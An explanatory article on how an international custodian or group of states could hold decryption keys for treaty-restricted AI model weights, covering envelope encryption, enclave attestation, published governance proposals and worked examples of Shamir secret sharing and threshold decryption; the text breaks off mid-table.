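# International Custody of Decryption Keys for AI Models Restricted by Treaty

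## What would it mean for an international body to hold the keys to an AI model?

International key custody is an idea for enforcing limits that states might one day agree to place on artificial intelligence (AI) models. The developer of a treaty-limited model, meaning one whose use, copying or transfer is restricted by an agreement between states, would store it only in encrypted form. A body or state outside the developer's control, called the key custodian, would hold the decryption key, or a share of it, on behalf of the treaty's parties. Nobody could load the model without the custodian's cooperation. No such regime exists, but much of the technology for it does, because companies want to run their models on customers' computers without letting the customers copy them.

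### From a large file to a short key

A model like those behind today's chat assistants consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. To run the model, a computer turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

The weights are stored in an ordinary but very large file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, had 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and took up 1.56 terabytes, according to a blog post by Willison (2026). A file that size fits on a single consumer hard drive. A copy works exactly as well as the original, so anyone who wants to control the model by controlling the file has to guard every copy.

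Encryption reduces the problem of guarding terabytes of model data to that of guarding a short secret key. The developer encrypts the model file with the key, typically 256 random bits (32 bytes), and gets back a file of about the same size that looks like noise. If the cipher is sound, a thief who steals the encrypted file can't read it without the key. The Kimi K3 file is nearly fifty billion times as long as such a key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore allows weaker security for the encrypted file, which can sit in ordinary cloud storage, than for the place where decryption happens.

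In practice a second key usually encrypts the first. Engineers call this envelope encryption, and they say that the second key "wraps" the first. Write *W* for the weights, *K* for the data key that encrypts them and *M* for a master key that belongs to the custodian. The developer computes two things:

- the encrypted model, *C* = E(*K*, *W*)
- the wrapped key, *X* = E(*M*, *K*)

*C* and *X* can travel together, since neither is any use without *M*. To recover the weights, the custodian unwraps *K* from *X*, and the machine that will run the model then uses *K* to decrypt *C*. The custodian handles only a few dozen bytes and never has to receive the file or see the weights. If the parties appointed a new custodian, someone would have to re-wrap *K* but would not have to re-encrypt the terabytes in *C*.

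Nobody on the custodian's staff needs to be able to read *M* either. A key management system stores keys internally and performs only a few permitted operations with them, such as "decrypt". Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that getting at the weights then requires authorization under the system's policy rather than "knowing the key". A treaty body that ran such a system would mostly administer a policy on which requests to grant. Anyone who can edit that policy effectively has the key. In an example from their white paper, an intruder takes over a cloud administrator's account, adds a permission and decrypts the weights.

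Developers can also wrap a data key for particular chips. This relies on public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that alone can decrypt it. A chip can have such a pair, with the private key locked inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest encrypting a model's weights to the public keys of chosen chips, so that no others can run it. Inspectors who know where those chips are would then know where all use of the model takes place. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a related design that puts an AI chip and a supervising processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure. The supervising processor encrypts weights before they leave the device, possibly so that only specific other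 devices can decrypt them.

Once someone has chosen which chips to wrap the data key for, those chips can unwrap it without the custodian. If the data key is wrapped under a master key instead, the custodian must take part whenever a machine needs the data key again, which may be at every use or, if the custodian only keeps a spare, in a rare emergency.

### Why the key has to go to a machine

The weights ordinarily have to be decrypted while the model runs, because the multiplications use the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted data, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models at their usual size and speed. It has improved since. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced a language model that works on encrypted prompts at two tokens (word fragments) per second. The model has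 eight billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as Kimi K3, and it encrypts the user's prompt, not the weights.

So the key has to reach a machine that will hold the decrypted weights in memory, and under a treaty that machine would often be in the country whose use of the model is restricted. The usual solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can decrypt and run code without revealing the contents to the machine's owner. Even the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that would let an engineer inspect the running program.

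Attestation lets a custodian in another country tell a real enclave from an imitation. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints that change if the input changes at all) of its firmware, its boot process and the program it is about to run. It signs these fingerprints with a private key built into the hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how an auditor compares the signed fingerprint with the one published for the program's public source code. Two states that distrust each other could both do this if the build process is reproducible, meaning that each can compile the same source code itself and should get the same program, and therefore the same fingerprint.

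The protection must cover the specialized chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, and a large model needs many of them at once. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart could cite it only for single NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now offers it on three generations of chips and, with the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, across a whole rack.

### One release, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps by which a company can deliver an encrypted model to a customer's data centre, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the central exchange in four. Neither document mentions treaties. If a treaty body took the place of the company's key service, a release would go roughly like this:

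1. The developer encrypts the weights and wraps the data key under the custodian's master key. The parties agree on which software, firmware and chips may run the model, and the custodian records their fingerprints as reference values.
2. The data centre's operator copies the encrypted model onto its machines and starts the approved program inside an enclave. At this point the program is running but has no model to run.
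3. The enclave asks the custodian for the key, and the custodian replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The enclave returns a signed attestation that includes the nonce, along with the wrapped data key and a temporary public key that it has just generated.
5. The custodian compares the evidence with its reference values. NVIDIA's verifier rejects a request if the evidence is stale, if the firmware or software differs from what it expects, if someone has switched off a security feature, or if the chips are in an unapproved state. The nonce stops an impostor from replaying an honest machine's old answer.
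6. If everything matches, the custodian unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can open the message.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts taking requests.

The custodian handles evidence and a key in this exchange, but it does not see the weights or anything that users type. That should matter to a government that doesn't want an international body to see what it asks its models. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* separates the key-release authority from the model's provider, the owner of the data and the operator of the machines. The operator can still shut the program down or cut the network at any time, so a custodian could prevent a model from running but could not force the operator to keep it running.

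The check in step 5 covers which program is running on which hardware, so it can enforce only certain kinds of treaty rule. "Only the version with the misuse filter" can easily be written as a list of approved fingerprints, but "no military use" can't, at least not without further help. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip searching a computer system for weaknesses cannot detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

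Approving a single release is also not enough, because the enclave has the key from then on and software changes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026, calls for release conditions that accompany the model and for authorization that stays current. It describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a new open format for such conditions from a company called OPAQUE. The format is at an early stage; according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, its public demonstration runs on synthetic evidence rather than real chips.

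### Who might hold the key, and what they could do with it

The literature has no settled list of possible custodians, but it mentions roughly three kinds. One is an inspectorate, whose technical staff would make their own assessment of a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar body as part of a mechanism called model locking, in which chips would encrypt a model's weights during training. The laboratory could train and test the model but would need a key from an oversight body to deploy it or pass it on. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organization or a consortium of safety evaluators, and it would assess the risks before deciding whether to provide the key. The lock would not stop the laboratory from misusing the model internally.

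A neutral escrow agent would have a narrower job. It would not judge the model, and would release the key only when the conditions in a written agreement were met. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a rule that a state may not deploy a new model until it has shared it with certain others. Aarne and Petrie think chips could hardly enforce that rule without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider. However, Petrie and colleagues think it would currently be extremely difficult to find or create an entity that all the major powers would trust with powers of inspection and enforcement.

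States could also split the key among themselves, each holding a share, instead of giving it to a separate body. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes something similar for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work. The project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founding member part of the encrypted file. This divides the file rather than the key, but the intention seems much the same.

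The parties would have to decide how much the custodian may do, whichever kind they chose. A custodian that simply holds a key must not lose or leak it, and must hand it over when the agreement requires. An escrow agent might have no more power than that.

The power to refuse permission is larger, and a body can have it without holding any decryption key. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences, which are cryptographic permits that a chip needs before it will perform certain work. If the permits expire, the issuer can withdraw permission by declining to renew them. Aarne and Petrie imagine blocs of states with this power over one another, each able to disable much of the others' AI computing. They do not expect the blocs to use it often. It would be valuable in bargaining, because states that had fallen behind could press the leaders to slow down or share.

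A custodian could also use the key itself. With the master key, the wrapped data key, a copy of the encrypted file and enough chips, it could decrypt and run the model regardless of its mandate. An inspectorate might want this ability so that it could run its own tests. If the parties do not want the custodian to have it, they can withhold the encrypted file or design the key system to release keys only to approved enclaves and never to a person.

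### What custody depends on

Custody works only if the custodian's key is the sole way to access the weights, which requires three things. First, no unencrypted copy may survive elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about insecure backups and advise developers either to destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is in place or to train inside an enclave from the start. Second, the hardware must keep its keys safe from people who have physical possession of it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that chips would withstand physical attack without substantial hardening, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can extract its secrets. Third, the developer must never have published the weights. Kimi K3 has been open to download since July 2026, so encrypting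 Moonshot's own copy now would not restrict anyone who already has another copy.

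## Who has proposed international key custody, and what do the proposals say?

Little has been written directly about international key custody. Forethought, a research group, covers the idea in one row of a table and a footnote. A white paper by a team with a member from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, covers it in about a page. Other researchers have proposed that states share control of other things, such as pieces of the model itself or the right to change the rules that chips follow. Some of those schemes could have much the same effect as custody without anyone holding a decryption key outside the chips.

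### Dividing a joint project's weights among its founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposes a single international project, in which the United States and several allies would build artificial general intelligence together, rather than a treaty that limits everyone's models. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Members would stop training frontier models on their own. Under the attached draft treaty, they would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that make up the run).

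Forethought's proposed project would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other governments and large companies could buy in as non-founding members. Forethought would invite China to join this way because it presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. It would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

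Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one possible method, a standard way to divide a secret so that a chosen number of pieces can rebuild it.

The main purpose is to guard against the United States, which would host half of the project's data centres. Forethought worries that the US government might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. Kill switches that the leaders of every founding state had access to would serve the same purpose. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

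Dividing the encrypted weights would not by itself prevent such a seizure. If a project used its models around the clock, its data centres, many of them on US soil, would always hold decrypted weights. A government that seized the machines there would not need the other founders' parts unless the hardware blocked its access to the weights. Forethought does not specify such hardware or say whether the founders would agree once per model or every time a machine loaded it.

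The voting rules matter as much as the encryption, because releasing weights and deploying a model both count as "major decisions". Votes follow equity, which Forethought would distribute like this:

- 52% to the United States
- 15% to the other eight founders together
- 10% to all countries in good standing, a group that includes non-members that refrain from frontier training
- 23% for sale in stages to non-founding members, including companies, though only countries could vote

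Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Since everyone else has at most 48% of the equity, no major decision could normally pass against US opposition. The voting rule gives the United States a veto over releasing a model, but the encryption does not enforce it, because six of the other eight founders could combine their parts and decrypt the weights without the United States.

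If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the remaining 77% of the equity. The United States, with 52%, would then have 67.5% of the countries' share, just over two thirds. Forethought does not explain whether the threshold applies to all equity or only to equity with votes attached. If only voting equity counts, the required agreement of six founders would be the only thing preventing the United States from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty omits that requirement, the division of the weights and the kill switches, so governments that adopted it as written would get a US-led project without the main safeguards against the United States.

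Forethought describes all this as work in progress and does not plan to continue it. The author has also become more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems safe.

### Locking a model until an outside body releases it

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and six co-authors, 2025) describes an arrangement closer to the usual picture of a custodian. It covers a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt very large training runs. One of these controls is model locking, in which a laboratory needs an oversight body's key to deploy its model. The idea comes from a 2024 report on hardware guarantees by Petrie and others.

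By default, a secure processor would encrypt any piece of the weights that left an AI chip. Governments would have to require developers to do large or risky training only on chips with this feature. Auditors would visit training sites to confirm that the feature was in use, and someone would monitor the models that known laboratories publish, because a release without the body's permission would be a clear breach. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention "multiparty decryption protocols", in which several parties must jointly authorize a release, but they do not develop the idea or suggest who the parties might be.

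They rate the mechanism as difficult to implement because it requires changes to the chips, and they cite an estimate that the research would take one to five years. They expect the lock to resist tampering well if the hardware is secure.

The description is less clear about what the oversight body would hand over. In one passage, the weights remain unusable outside authorized environments unless the body "grants a key". In another, only authorized chips, or chips that the body holds, could decrypt and run the model. A laboratory that receives the key can decrypt the weights and copy them anywhere, so the body's control ends with its first approval. If the body instead authorizes particular chips, and the weights never leave those chips, it keeps some control over where the model runs. The description also does not specify how much risk would justify a refusal or whether a laboratory could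 appeal.

Because the lock does not stop misuse inside the laboratory, Al Ramiah and colleagues call it a tool to delay or gate deployment, and recommend pairing it with limits on computing power or with licences that take effect before the weights exist. How much this weakness matters depends on the treaty's purpose. A lock could be very useful against theft or premature public release. But a laboratory that used its model only in-house, for instance to write software or do AI research, would never have to ask for the key, and neither would a government that controlled the laboratory.

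### Dividing the model itself, or the decision to train it

An older idea is to give each party a piece of the model, without encryption. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* because the cryptographic methods for joint control were too slow for training large neural networks. Splitting a network requires little extra computation by comparison, but one party might retrain the part it lacks. The researchers measured how much training it takes to restore the original performance of image classifiers and game-playing agents, given some of the network's parameters and either the training data or a simulator of its environment. The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and their place in the network, and the game-playing agents were harder to restore.

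Scher and Thiergart describe an international version in which a country could run most of a model in its own data centres while one internationally monitored data centre did a small but crucial part of the work, such as a single layer. Most of the country's chips would need no direct monitoring. Inspectors at the central site could presumably count how often the country used the model and stop the model by switching off their part. This would be a form of per-use authorization, meaning that the model cannot run unless an outside party cooperates each time.

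The 2018 experiments suggest a weakness in this plan. The country that trained the model probably still has the data and chips, so it may be able to train a replacement for the missing layer. It might even have kept a copy. Encryption is stronger in this respect because training data does not help anyone guess a random 256-bit key. A split model would need a limit on training, while an encrypted model needs hardware that does not leak the weights once they are decrypted. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) included shared control of models among the technical problems that still needed work.

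In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggested that several parties might have to consent before anyone could unlock the computing power for a risky training run. They compared this to permissive action links, the devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Because the scheme would control access to chips before training, it would not restrict a model that someone had already trained.

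### Signing the rules for chips

The April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) describe in far more detail how states could jointly control AI hardware. They build on the tamper-proof enclosure in which a processor monitors an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie propose installing the public keys of certain states, called approvers, in that processor when the device is assembled. The processor would accept new firmware, which could change the rules about what the chip may compute, only if every approver had signed it. Each update would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip without a current update would lock or switch to more restrictive rules.

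The approvers' keys are for signing, so a thief who stole one could not use it to decrypt a model, or to change the rules without the other approvers' signatures. The decryption keys would stay inside the chips allowed to run the models, so no international body would need to hold a spare copy.

However, states that control the rules can control the weights indirectly. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a rule that models from training runs above a certain size may never move to a device without the same protections. They also describe licences for specific actions, which could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. If chips needed such a licence to load a particular model, the governments would in effect have per-use authorization, and there would be no master key to steal. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar idea, giving states a veto over new, scaled-up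 deployments of existing models, though they expect it to be difficult to implement.

The same hardware could also let a leading state deploy its model on another state's chips, an arrangement Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. The second state could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe this access as irrevocable, which would reassure a state that feared being cut off later but would not suit a treaty whose parties wanted to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. The parties would have to choose between these aims before delivering the model.

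Aarne and Petrie also note that a state would have to compromise a large number of devices to get around limits on training, but that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Hardware that is secure enough to enforce a training limit may therefore not be secure enough to protect weights. A custodian that released keys to enclaves would have the same problem.

### Restricting training instead

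Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take another approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the most fully drafted treaty in this group. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. MIRI considers such systems likely to cause human extinction if developers build them with anything like today's methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement and would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto.

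The draft sets its limits by the amount of computation in a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans new training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a run needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site.
- For models that predate the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

Existing models could stay in use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors would check that the chips' owners were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because many of these have public weights, they think it is infeasible to stop people from using them but feasible to prevent large modifications.

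Articles I to IX, which contain the limits on training, chips and research, do not give anyone custody of a decryption key. The international controls apply to the hardware. For example, the monitoring methods may include a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. If the agreement's technical body cannot tell what certain chips are doing, the owner has to power them off.

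The technical body could demand checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from any monitored training run, including the finished model, which is more than a key custodian needs. A state that objected to giving an outside body a key might object even more to giving it the model, although these models would be fairly small.

The focus on training assumes that a treaty would take effect before models become dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. Models have improved a great deal since then, so there is now a stronger reason for a treaty to restrict the use of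 existing models. Key custody is one way to do this, at least for models whose weights have never been public.

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 assessment of ways to govern AI systems in use, gives cryptographic keys an international role, but again for signing. A signature lets someone in another country check that a claim came from a recognised source and has not been altered. The paper rates signing as robust even when the company deploying a model does not cooperate. States would first have to agree on whose signatures to recognise, the infrastructure for the keys, and a policy for checking signatures.

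*Beyond Training* leaves little room for an international custodian. Under its proposals, international agreements would coordinate verification, while domestic regulators and marketplaces would enforce the rules as models run. A treaty body that had to approve a model each time it was loaded would conflict with this division, because it would be enforcing rules internationally. A custodian that held only a spare key for emergencies would conflict less, because it would have no part in ordinary use.

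### The proposals compared

Only the first two rows describe arrangements where outsiders would hold what is needed to decrypt a laboratory's model. The remaining rows show what other parties would control instead.

| Proposal | Who would have control | What they could unlock or permit | What is unspecified or not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2026 | Nine founding states, each with a part of the encrypted weights | The joint project's models, if six founders agree | Protection of weights on running machines; how often founders must agree |
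| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | A national regulator, a treaty organization or a consortium of evaluators | Deployment or transfer of a trained model | Whether the key goes to the laboratory or to chips; grounds for refusal; use inside the laboratory |
| Martic and colleagues, 2018 | Several parties, each with part of the network | Joint training and use of the model | How hard it would be to rebuild a missing part of a modern language model |
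| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Several parties whose consent is necessary | Computing power for a risky training run | Models that already exist |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | A monitored data centre that computes a crucial part of the model | Each use of the model | How to stop a country from replacing the missing part |
| Petrie and colleagues; Aarne and Petrie, 2025 | States with signing keys; decryption keys stay in the chips | Changes to chips' rules, and licences for certain actions | Which states would sign |
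| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | US and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body under the Executive Council | Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Control of existing models that are dangerous to run |
| *Beyond Training*, 2026 | A signer that the participating states recognise | Nothing; a signature only lets others check a claim | Custody of decryption keys |

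## How can a key be divided so that no single state can use it?

States that do not trust any one custodian could divide the key among themselves, but cutting it into pieces works badly. If nine states each took a ninth of a 256-bit key, about 28 bits, any eight of them could find the missing piece by trying about 270 million possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. If four states lost their pieces, nobody could recover the key. The parties would instead want an exact quorum, in which any *k* of the *n* holders can use the key but any *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to do this with school algebra.

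### Sharing a secret

In a 2-of-3 scheme, the person who sets it up, called the dealer, chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value and gives each of the three holders a different point on it. Any two holders can work out the line from their points and find the secret, but one holder alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that the dealer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three shares are:

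- f(1) = 8
- f(2) = 11
- f(3) = 14

Any two holders can recover the secret. For example, holders 1 and 3 see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. They then go one step back from holder 1's value of 8 to get the secret, 5.

Holder 1 alone knows only that f(1) = 8. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If the secret were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. Using remainders is essential because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, holder 3 could work out from the share 14 that the secret must be 11, 8, 5 or 2.

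Larger quorums need curves instead of lines, since it takes *k* points to determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. To require six of nine shares, the dealer would choose five random coefficients and replace 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key. Five holders who pooled their shares would still find every key equally likely, however much computing power they had. Each share is about as long as the key, so each state would have to protect only about 32 bytes.

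Padlocks can enforce the same rule, but not conveniently. Shamir cites an old puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. By the same reasoning, nine states with a quorum of six would need 126 locks, and each state would hold 56 keys.

### Using the key without rebuilding it

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert magnetic cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Under a treaty, such a device would have to be on some state's territory, and anyone who controlled it while it contained the key could copy the key and use it from then on without a quorum. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US National Institute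 of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that secret sharing protects a key in storage, but that the key must be reassembled before a conventional algorithm can use it.

Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder applies its own share to the encrypted message and passes on only the result, and the combined results give the decrypted message. A small example with RSA, a widely used public-key method, shows how. Let the public modulus be 33 and the private key 7, and let the message be a data key with the value 5. Wrapping it with the matching public key gives 26. Someone with the whole private key would unwrap it by computing 26⁷ modulo 33, which is 5. Instead, three holders have the exponents 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7:

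- Holder 1 computes 26² and gets 16.
- Holder 2 computes 26⁴ and gets 25.
- Holder 3 computes 26¹ and gets 26.

The product 16 × 25 × 26 is 10,400, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. That remainder is the data key, and nobody has assembled the private key at any point. The method works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. This simple version needs all three holders, but Brandão and colleagues also describe versions that need only *k* of *n* holders. The numbers would be far larger in practice. NIST currently asks for RSA moduli of at least 3,072 bits in such schemes.

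In a treaty regime, the message would be the wrapped data key of a model, and the recipient would be a secure enclave in some data centre. Each state could check the enclave's attestation against its own list of approved software and chips, then encrypt its partial result so that only that enclave could read it. The states would have to do these checks separately, because if they all relied on one server, whoever controlled it could get them to decrypt for the wrong machine even though the key was divided.

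The enclave still ends up with the data key, so a flaw in the enclave could expose that model. But it never receives the master key, so any other models wrapped under that key stay protected.

Threshold decryption also can't prevent a quorum from colluding. Six states in a 6-of-9 scheme could secretly pool their shares, rebuild the master key and keep it, and the other three might never find out. Hardware that blocks the export of a share would make this harder, as long as the states could not open their own hardware.

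### Creating, checking and renewing the shares

A dealer who creates the master key and then divides it knows the whole key and may keep a copy. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes it as a joint procedure in which the parties combine their own random contributions into a shared key that never exists in one place.

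The earlier example can be built this way. Each of the three holders secretly picks a random line, keeps one point on it and sends the other two holders one point each. Everyone then adds up the points they have, again modulo 17:

| | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1's line, 9 + 4*x* | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Holder 2's line, 2 + 15*x* | 0 | 15 | 13 |
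| Holder 3's line, 11 + *x* | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Sum, which is the holder's share | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The shares are the same as before, and the secret is 9 + 2 + 11 = 22, or 5 modulo 17. Nobody has computed that sum, because each holder knows only its own starting number. With public-key methods, the procedure also produces a public key. A developer can use it to wrap a model's data key without anyone's permission, but only a quorum can unwrap the data key. Distributed generation does not restrict the developer, who chose the data key and had the unencrypted weights to begin with.

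A dishonest dealer could also hand out inconsistent shares. If holder 3 received 10 instead of 14, holders 1 and 2 would still recover 5, but holders 1 and 3 would get 7, and holders 2 and 3 would get 13. The states might not discover this until they needed the key in an emergency years later. Verifiable secret sharing lets holders check their shares at the start. In one common version, the dealer publishes *A* = *g*⁵ and *B* = *g*³, where *g* is a public number. The calculations use a kind of arithmetic in which, for numbers of realistic size, it is infeasible to work out the exponents from *A* and *B*. Holder *i*, with share *s*, checks that *gˢ* = *A* × *Bⁱ*. A correct share passes because *s* = 5 + 3*i*, and the check reveals neither the secret nor the slope.

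Similar checks can catch a holder who sends a false partial result during decryption. Without them, one state could spoil every release and the others would not know which state was responsible. NIST does not require schemes to prevent such sabotage. Brandão and Peralta accept schemes in which a malicious party can stop the procedure, as long as the key stays secret and availability is not critical to the application. They are particularly interested in schemes that identify the culprit. Such a scheme would be valuable under a treaty because, although a state could still obstruct a release, the others would know it was responsible.

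Even well-guarded shares may leak over the years, and a thief could collect them one at a time. To guard against this, the holders can periodically refresh their shares by moving to a new line with the same starting point. If the holders in the example jointly changed the slope from 3 to 11, their shares would become 16, 10 and 4, and the secret would still be 5. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would draw a line through 8 and 10 and get 6 instead of 5. The holders can refresh the shares without a dealer and without rebuilding the secret, and Brandão and colleagues note that they can change *k* and *n* at the same time. The parties to a treaty could therefore add a new holder without encrypting anything again.

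Refreshing works only if the holders erase their old shares. Six states that kept theirs could still combine them, whatever the current rules were. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can't access it. Refreshing also doesn't help if an intruder is still inside a holder's system, because the intruder will read the new share.

Most of these techniques are decades old, but standards for them are still being prepared. By November 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds, including some for threshold decryption, distributed key generation and verifiable sharing. The full submissions, with working code, are still to come. Many of the proposals concern digital signatures, and only two are in the category for encryption and decryption with NIST's own public-key standards. States that want to divide a decryption key today can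 find published methods and software, but no official standard to write into a treaty.

### Dividing the key or dividing the weights

Forethought would give each founding member part of the encrypted weights rather than a share of a key. Shamir's method works on any data, including a model file, but each share is then as large as the file. For a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, nine shares would take up 14 terabytes, and six states would have to send more than 9 terabytes to rebuild the file. Brandão and colleagues mention methods whose shares can be up to *k* times smaller, where *k* is the quorum. With a quorum of six, each state's share could be about 0.26 terabytes. These methods keep the file secret only if an attacker's computing power is limited, but the file's encryption already depends on the same assumption.

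It seems better to divide the key than the encrypted model file. Dividing the file helps only while nobody has a complete copy, and a data centre that runs the model will probably keep the whole encrypted file on its disks. A government that seized the data centre would then need only the key. If the key is divided, copies of the encrypted file can be kept wherever is convenient, which also protects against losing the file.

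A third option is to divide the unencrypted model. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a monitored data centre compute one crucial layer. That data centre would take part in every answer the model gives, whereas the holders of a key take part only when a machine loads the model. The country could keep its other data centres secret, which may matter to a military, but it might still retrain the missing layer.

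### When the vote and the quorum disagree

Forethought's two-thirds rule for nine founding members gives a quorum of six. If using a key requires *k* of its *n* holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block its use, so any four founders could do so here. The four founders outside the Five Eyes alliance would be just enough to block it.

The six states do not have to include the United States, so the encryption would not enforce the American veto over releases, which rests on 52% of the votes. Any six of the other eight founders (28 possible groups) could decrypt the model, although doing so would break the agreement.

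The draft treaty text does not require six founders to agree, which could create the opposite problem. The United States could reach two thirds of the votes with the support of non-founding members that had bought another 15% of the equity. The decision would be lawful, but if the founders had divided the weights, the United States would have only one of the six parts needed to carry it out. The other eight founders could ignore the vote, and neither the treaty nor the mathematics would provide a way to settle the dispute.

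The states could avoid both problems by designing the shares to match the voting rule. Shamir suggested giving more important members several shares. Suppose the United States received four shares, the other eight founders received one each, and the quorum was nine of the twelve shares. The eight could not reach nine without the United States, and the United States would need five of them, making six of the nine founders. This would enforce both the American veto and the two-thirds rule for founders.

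A fixed division of the key would not reflect the votes of non-founding members, which change as they buy equity. The founders could issue new key shares after every sale, or they could have hardware count the votes. On the chips that Petrie and Aarne propose, different kinds of rule change could need approval from different parties, and such a chip could presumably check a weighted vote before it released a key. The states would then depend on the chip to enforce the rule, whereas with secret sharing a group below the quorum lacks the information to reconstruct the key. Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that alter the rules for later updates, so a treaty would have to specify who may change the quorum.

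### Theft and lock-out

A higher quorum makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. To balance these risks, Shamir suggests *n* = 2*k* − 1, where *n* is the number of shares and *k* is the quorum. For nine holders with one share each, the quorum is five. The key can then be recovered after the loss of any four shares, and a thief who has four of the remaining five still learns nothing about the key.

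To put rough numbers on this, suppose that in a given year each of nine holders has a 0.1 chance of letting its share leak and a 0.1 chance of being unavailable, whether through an accident, a war or a refusal to cooperate. Suppose also that the holders fail independently of one another. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the risks shift:

| Quorum | Chance that enough shares leak to rebuild the key | Chance that too few holders are available |
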